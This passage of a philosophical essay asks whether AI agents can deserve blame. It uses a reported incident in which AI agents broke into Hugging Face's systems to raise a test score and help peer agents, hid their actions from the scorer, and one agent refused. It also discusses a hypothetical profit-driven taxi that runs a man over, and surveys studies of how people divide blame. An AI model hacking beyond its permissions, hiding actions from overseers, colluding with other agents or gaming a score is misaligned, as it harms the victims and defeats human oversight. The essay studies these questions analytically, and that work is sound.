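But people also act against reasons they recognise, and that doesn't show that they can't act on those reasons. Fischer and Ravizza require only that an agent, reasoning in the same way, would act on a good enough reason in at least one possible situation. If the agent that refused ran on the same model as the others and reasoned in much the same way, its refusal is some evidence that they could meet this standard.

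The agents' written reasoning can differ from their actual reasons for acting. There is some reason to take it seriously here, because the agents worked hard to disguise their actions but seemed to assume that the scorer would not read their reasoning, so they had little motive to misrepresent it. However, people can be sincere and still wrong about their own motives, and the same may be true of a model. METR also had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts to review, so it had to leave much of the reading to AI tools that it describes as often unreliable.

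In the main reply to Semler, the philosopher Carissa Véliz argues that an agent must have some experience of pleasure and pain to understand why harm matters. Semler answers that someone who has never been a refugee can still understand why another person's being one matters morally. She admits, though, that everyone in such examples is conscious, so her claim about beings with no experience at all is partly speculative. She also thinks there is "still a long road ahead" before any existing machine is a genuine moral agent. Her argument removes one reason for ruling out the July agents, but it does not show that they qualify.

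### Tesber the taxi

Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024), in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, bypass much of this dispute by asking what the agent cares about. In their example, Travis is a taxi driver who wants only to maximise his profit. In a dark, narrow lane, a man lying in the road blocks his way. Stopping would delay him and nobody is watching, so he runs the man over. Tesber, a self-driving taxi with the same goal, detects the same facts and does the same thing. Travis is to blame because he is indifferent to the man's life, and they think Tesber is to blame for the same reason.

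Their argument has three main steps:

1. An agent is blameworthy for an act if the act happens because the agent lacks a desire for something right or good, such as a desire not to kill people.
2. AI systems can have desires.
3. Tesber runs the man over because it lacks the desire not to kill.

The second step is consistent with several leading theories, on which a desire is a state that plays a certain role, such as making an agent tend to do whatever it thinks will bring about a result. Tesber's pursuit of profit fits that description. Only theories that define desire by feelings pose a problem, and even these do not rule out machine desires, because nobody knows which physical systems can have feelings.

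One of the theories makes it doubtful that most language models have any desires while they are in use. It identifies desires with the workings of a system that learns from rewards. Altehenger and colleagues imagine that Tesber keeps learning in this way as it drives, but most language models stop learning from rewards when their training ends.

The third step requires an account of how an absence can explain something. A lack of rain can explain why crops failed, because it could easily have rained. Aliens' failure to bring eternal life to Earth does not explain it, even though the crops would have survived if they had, because that could not easily have happened. Altehenger and colleagues say that Tesber could easily have had a desire not to kill, because its designers could have given it one. A toddler or a dog could not easily have had such a desire, so its absence does not explain what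 they do, and they are not to blame.

This is the least convincing part of the argument. It implies that a machine can be blamed because engineers could easily have changed it, while a toddler can't be blamed because nobody could have changed the toddler. If Tesber was easy to change, that seems a better reason to blame the engineers than to blame Tesber.

Altehenger and colleagues also answer the objection that designers manipulate machines. Travis may be ruthless because of a terrible childhood, or because wicked neuroscientists tampered with his brain. That might make it unfair to punish him, but he is still ruthless. In the same way, Tesber's ruthlessness doesn't depend on how it came to care only about profit.

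The answer works because they mean only a mild form of blame. They think it is fitting to disapprove and to think badly of Tesber for what it did, but they do not claim that it deserves resentment or punishment. Courtenage could accept that Tesber is ruthless and still deny that it is responsible in the fuller sense.

This milder blame plausibly applies to the July agents, if they have desires at all. They put a test score and the interests of their peers ahead of another company's security, while recognising that this was wrong. But they were also willing to help one another even when this put them at some disadvantage, which people usually admire, so even a judgement about what they cared about would be mixed.

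### What could researchers measure?

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, 2026) distinguishes moral performance, which is giving morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them because of the considerations that make them appropriate. A model may produce such answers merely by imitating moral reasoning from its training data, which the paper calls the facsimile problem. It recommends tests designed to tell imitation from competence.

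Researchers could test the artificial agent that controls the sluice by describing a flooded field with sheep in it and then varying the details. The agent's decision should stay the same if the sheep are black instead of white, but change if they are made of plastic. An agent that has only learned to associate the word "sheep" with caution will wrongly be just as cautious about plastic sheep. Unusual cases like this are the most informative because the answers are less likely to have been in the agent's training data.

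Moral understanding can be broken down similarly. Semler uses a list of abilities from the philosopher Alison Hills, which includes following someone else's explanation of why an act is wrong, explaining it in one's own words, and reaching the right conclusion about a similar case. Researchers could test all of these. They could also test Keshet's charge that a model may say in one conversation that people ought to keep promises, defend breaking them in another, and be unable to reconcile the two. Passing that last test would show that a model was consistent, but Keshet could still deny that it meant what it said.

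The best evidence about the July agents would come from putting them in the same situation again with one thing changed. For example, the target could be a practice server owned by OpenAI, or no peers could be asking for help. If the agents held back more often when the victim was a real company than when it was a practice server, their recognition that the attack was wrong had some effect on what they did, but if they attacked both as readily, it probably had none. METR ran its own experiments, but it could not query the internal model most involved in the incident, and its agreement with OpenAI did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI published a report on the same day, but Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company had still not disclosed everything.

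Tests like these would help most with deliberation. They would help much less with freedom, because Courtenage's threshold for it has no units. Researchers could measure how much an agent's choices vary, but they would not know how much variation, or what kind, makes an agent free.

### All-or-nothing and graded verdicts

The flowchart of Constantinescu and colleagues can only classify an agent as responsible or not responsible. If a "yes" requires meeting a condition as well as a normal adult does, the July agents are not responsible, because they fail at least the freedom and deliberation conditions. Adam's app and even a thermometer would get the same verdict. Relaxing the standard enough for the agents to pass would mean treating them as full moral agents, as open to blame as human hackers. Neither result seems right for agents that planned a break-in over several days but may not have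 understood why it mattered.

The narrow reading of the 2022 argument also implies that these agents have no responsibility, because it allows degrees only for full moral agents. The wide reading can take into account how far they meet each condition. As a group, the agents did well on causation and on knowledge of the circumstances. Limited evidence suggests that they could weigh moral reasons. Their freedom is disputed, but if they had a little, they may have been responsible to a small degree.

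But the wide reading still requires an agent to meet every condition to some extent. Courtenage thinks that a machine's design normally takes away its freedom completely, and Keshet thinks that language models have no commitments at all. If either is right, the agents had no responsibility, however well they met the other conditions. Adopting a graded view therefore does not answer these sceptics. Anyone who concludes that the agents were partly responsible has to show that design and training reduce the abilities in question without removing them.

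*Moral Agency in Silico* (2024) calls language models "partial moral agents" already, because they respond to reasons and adjust their answers to moral dilemmas, and it holds that they do not need consciousness for this. But it relies on Floridi and Sanders's definition of a moral agent, which a system can meet without being to blame for anything. A model that adjusts its answers has also shown only moral performance so far.

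A graded view has the clear advantage of distinguishing between agents that took part in the same attack. Some agents coordinated the break-in, while others may have taken part only briefly. If any of them were responsible, they were surely not all equally responsible. The flowchart could separate them from the agent that refused, since that agent did not help cause the break-in, but it would have to give the same result for the coordinators and the briefest participants.

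## If an AI system were partly responsible, would people be less responsible?

Michael Zimmerman rejected the assumption that blame is a fixed amount to be divided among the parties, writing in 1985 that responsibility "is not to be cut up, like a pie". If he is right, the agents that broke into Hugging Face could be slightly responsible without making OpenAI any less responsible.

Alex Kaiserman agrees, and gives the example of two assassins who independently shoot the same man at the same moment. Either bullet would have killed him. Each assassin is fully responsible for the death, although Chockler and Halpern's formula would give each a score of 1/2. If blame were a fixed sum, a killer could reduce his share by finding helpers. *who is responsible*, a text from Indiana University, describes someone who finds his rival in a pit and recruits a million people to drop in a grain of sand each.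 On the fixed-sum view, nobody would be to blame to any significant degree, which is absurd.

Compensation is different. If a victim has lost $100,000, the payments should add up to $100,000, so one defendant pays less when another pays more. This may be why people find it natural to divide blame as well.

Another person's involvement can still make a difference. Suppose a man plants a bomb outside his enemy's house and lights the fuse, which fizzles out. A passer-by who also hates the victim relights it, and the victim dies. Kaiserman thinks the bomber is less responsible for the death than if his own fuse had burned down. But his responsibility would be reduced by the same amount if lightning had relit the fuse, even though lightning can't be blamed for anything. The reduction depends on how far the bomber's act brought about the death, not on whether someone else is to blame for the rest.

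The same test works for machines. Suppose a company's artificial agent opens the sluice gate and drowns the sheep. If a simple timer had opened the gate at the same moment, after the same warning signs, the company would have been just as able to foresee and prevent the drowning. The company is therefore equally responsible in both cases, even if the agent, unlike the timer, deserves some blame.

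An agent's abilities may give its owner an excuse. Leaving a gate to a trained keeper is more careful than leaving it to a nine-year-old, and a company with good evidence that its agent judges well is less to blame when the agent unexpectedly fails. But the excuse comes from the agent's reliability, so an equally reliable timer operating the gate would provide it too.

### Can good advice make its user more responsible?

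Constantinescu and colleagues cite Zimmerman's remark to support their claim that an AI adviser can increase its user's responsibility. In their example, a researcher has to choose between five lines of experiments with different implications for society. An app sets out the likely results of each and discusses them with her from several ethical points of view, and she then decides for herself. They argue that she meets the knowledge and deliberation conditions better than she would have alone, and so deserves more blame if she chooses badly and more praise if she chooses well.

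The claim about blame is plausible, because if the app warned her that one experiment could release a dangerous virus, she can't plead ignorance. But the difference between her and a colleague who had the same app on his phone and never opened it may be small. The knowledge condition depends on what a person could reasonably have known, and he could have known about the virus too.

The claim about praise is weaker. Good advice often makes the right decision easier, and on Nelkin's view people deserve less praise for doing what is easy. A researcher who worked out the dangers alone seems to deserve at least as much credit as one who had help.

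The argument also depends on the user being able to think through the information the app gives her. Suppose an AI system examines a patient's scan and reports that he does not have coronary artery disease. It gives no reasons, and his cardiologist cannot check the result. She sends him home, and he dies of a heart attack. The report gave her new information, but it did not improve her understanding of his heart or give her anything to deliberate about, so it did not make her more responsible for his death. She is still responsible for relying on it. How much blame she deserves for that depends on what she knew about the system's errors and whether she could have ordered another test.

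*Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease* reports a qualitative study of prospective users of an AI system that helps doctors rule out the disease. Most respondents thought that healthcare professionals should be fully responsible for using AI in medical decisions, but some cardiologists hesitated to accept this because the algorithms are opaque and can make mistakes. Both views are reasonable if the first is about the decision to use the system and the second is about errors that no doctor could have caught.

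Constantinescu and colleagues could reply that they had a different kind of app in mind, one that helps people reason instead of giving them answers. This reply protects their claim, but the claim then does not cover someone who simply accepts an answer.

People do seem to hold such users less responsible. Liu and Li (2026), in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, gave each of 300 adults one of three versions of a legal case that ended badly. In the first, the AI only searched and organised documents, and a human reviewer made the recommendation. In the second, the AI made a recommendation that the reviewer could examine and reject. In the third, the AI did most of the analysis, and the reviewer mainly checked for obvious procedural errors. On a scale from 1 to 7, the reviewer's average responsibility rating fell from 5.56 to 4.44 to 3.87, while the AI's rose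 from 1.99 to 3.22 to 4.76.

As the AI's role grew, the reviewer had less authority and fewer chances to step in, which is a good reason to hold him less responsible whatever one thinks of the AI. These figures may therefore reflect his reduced control rather than blame moving from him to the machine. The three versions changed the AI's role, the reviewer's authority and his chances to step in together, so the experiment cannot show which of them mattered.

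Advice can also protect the person who follows it. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from 2,808 people, including 248 German physicians. Participants read about a cancer patient who was harmed after a doctor accepted or rejected an AI system's advice about her chemotherapy dose. They then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision. Americans rated doctors who gave a non-standard dose 5.16 if the AI had recommended it and 4.74 if the AI had recommended the standard dose. German physicians made a similar distinction, but other Germans hardly did.

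The lower score for ignoring sound advice fits the claim that a well-advised person deserves more blame for a bad decision. The higher score suggests that unusual advice partly protects a doctor from blame. Every doctor in the experiment had an AI adviser, so the results don't show whether having one raises or lowers blame overall.

### How people divide blame between humans and AI

Psychologists can find out whom people blame, but not who deserves blame. Early experiments on self-driving cars gave conflicting results even about whom people blame. When a human and an automated driver both made mistakes, one team found that people blamed the automated driver less, while another found that they blamed it more.

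Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, help to explain when people blame the AI. They asked British and American adults about stories in which someone's bank account is hacked. Participants gave the AI and the person separate scores for blame from 0 to 100, so they could blame both fully. About 320 people took part in the two studies that produced these averages:

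| What happened | Blame for the AI | Blame for the person |
|---|---|---|
| A person told an AI to hack accounts, and it did | 47 | 87 |
| A person told an AI to make money, and it chose hacking | 74 | 50 |
| An AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 73 | 49 |
| An AI told a person to hack accounts, and the person did | 57 | 87 |
| An AI told a person to make money, and the person chose hacking | 26 | 94 |

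People assign the AI degrees of blame, but only roughly. The blame rises sharply once the AI chooses the method, then stays level even if the AI also chooses the goal. They also blame an AI less than a person in the same role. A hacker who picks the method gets a blame score of 94 if human and 74 if artificial.

Average ratings can also hide disagreement. In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, Petersen and Almor (2025) asked 122 students about "Dr. A.I.", a language model whose dangerous health advice put several people in hospital and killed one. The students' average rating of the AI's responsibility was 49 out of 100, but the most common answer was 0, followed by 50 and 100. Some of the apparent partial responsibility therefore came from averaging students who thought the AI was not responsible at all with those who thought it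 was fully responsible.

The students gave the company 71 on average and the patients 42. With the AI's 49, the total is more than 160, so people who rate each party on a separate scale do not treat responsibility as 100 points to share out.

People may still let one party's involvement affect how they judge another. In Carro and Lagnado's table, the person's blame is 87 when they order the hacking and 50 when they only ask for money and the AI chooses to hack. That drop is reasonable, because asking for money is less bad than ordering a crime. But a later study of 160 people used the same story about making money and described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. The user's blame fell from 50 to 28, although the user had done the same thing. When another study added a developer who had skipped the security tests, ratings of the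 user fell again, even though this user had also left the AI unsupervised. Ratings of the AI hardly changed.

If Zimmerman is right, describing the AI's parts separately gives no reason to blame the user less, because it adds no information about what the user knew or controlled.

Working with an AI can also increase the blame that people attract. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with 1,801 people, using stories about two-member teams processing loans at a bank. When the team did something wrong, such as discriminating against applicants, participants held a human member 7 to 14 points more responsible, out of 100, if the other member was an AI rather than a person. In one study, the averages were 66 with an AI teammate and 51 with a human one. Participants saw the AI as less autonomous, which seemed to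 explain the difference. The researchers had not registered their predictions in advance, so the result needs repeating.

This is compatible with the other results, because Liu and Li compared an AI that did a little with one that did a lot, whereas Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI with a human colleague. An AI seems able to reduce the blame on the people around it, but by less than another person doing the same job would.

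Courts often require jurors to assign percentages of fault that add up to 100, so a larger share for one party leaves less for the others. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* tested what happens to an AI system's share when the law does not allow it to have one. Each of 199 American mock jurors judged two cases, such as one in which an AI system deleted a company's data. At first they could divide fault between the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself, and 36 per cent gave the AI a share at least once. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again without it.

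Three jurors started with the same figures in one case: 10 per cent for the victim, 40 for the company, 35 for the user and 15 for the AI. The first moved the AI's whole share to the company, raising it to 55. The second kept the others' relative shares roughly the same, giving 12 to the victim, 47 to the company and 41 to the user. The third gave 25 to the victim, 45 to the user and 30 to the company, which was less than the company had before. In 73 per cent of the judgements that had blamed the AI, the victim's or user's share went up. Most of these increases were no larger than scaling up the remaining shares proportionally would produce, but in 27 per cent they were larger.

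### Would blaming AI let companies escape?

In *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, the philosopher Jan Wasserziehr argues that treating AI as a moral agent makes people forget that it is a tool built by people with their own, often corporate, interests. The more human these systems seem, the easier it is for their creators to avoid responsibility. Users can do the same. According to *Rethinking personhood and agency*, people may excuse a harmful outcome by saying that "the system decided".

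Some evidence supports the worry that blaming an AI reduces the blame placed on people. One mock juror gave the AI 65 per cent of the fault for the deleted data and declined to blame the company behind it separately. The evidence that the wording used to describe an AI affects how much people blame the company is less convincing. Petersen and Almor told some students that Dr. A.I. "made an error" and gave others a version that presented it as an instrument. In their statistical model, the first wording lowered the company's responsibility, but the company's raw average was higher with that wording (72) than with the other (69).

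The worry is about the effects of blaming AI, so it can't show that an AI system is never responsible. A company that argued "our agent is partly to blame, so we are less to blame" would also be assuming that there is a fixed amount of blame to divide. The law already has a way to reject that argument for human employees. In one Pennsylvania case, a jury assigned 19 per cent of the fault to an employee and 45 per cent to the employer. The court added the two, and the total of 64 per cent put the employer over the 60 per cent threshold at which it could be liable for all the damages. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* points out that courts could treat a company's AI system the same way.

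On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the July break-in, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times report *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. The state could not have sued the agents, because they are not legal persons, so its choice of defendant is not evidence of whether they deserve blame. If the state wins, OpenAI will be legally liable, but the agents might still be partly responsible morally. They will not become any more responsible if the state loses.

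*Artificial Moral Responsibility* (Tigard, 2021) argues that there is a workable way to hold machines responsible. Tigard asks which of the practices people use to hold one another responsible could extend to AI. One is imposing sanctions. People already fine corporations, although a corporation is unlikely to respond to punishment as a person should. Sanctions might improve an AI system's behaviour too, though Tigard expects them to work less well on a system that is more intelligent than people.

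Tigard accepts that this is less than the responsibility people ascribe to one another. A penalty could change a machine's behaviour without the machine deserving it, as with the well-trained dog on Schlick's account. Wasserziehr could therefore accept sanctions for AI systems, as long as nobody treated the sanctions as a substitute for blaming the people who built the systems.

We can also ask what blaming a machine would achieve. *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI* (Gogoshin, 2024) reviews the purposes philosophers have given for blame. Blame may discourage wrongdoing, teach people to notice moral reasons, make a wrongdoer feel remorse, or register a protest. Engineers can discourage bad behaviour in an AI system by retraining it, without blaming it. The philosopher Miranda Fricker describes remorse as "a pained moral perception" of the wrong one has done, and an AI system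 may be incapable of that. A protest would probably do more good if addressed to the company.

Gogoshin assumes that AI systems cannot deserve blame, and argues that this threatens nothing people ought to care about. Like Wasserziehr, Gogoshin thinks the people and agendas behind AI matter more. But a swindler who died last year may still deserve blame, although blame can no longer reform him. If an AI agent ever deserved blame, asking what people ought to care about would help them decide whether to express it, but the answer would not make the agent any less responsible.
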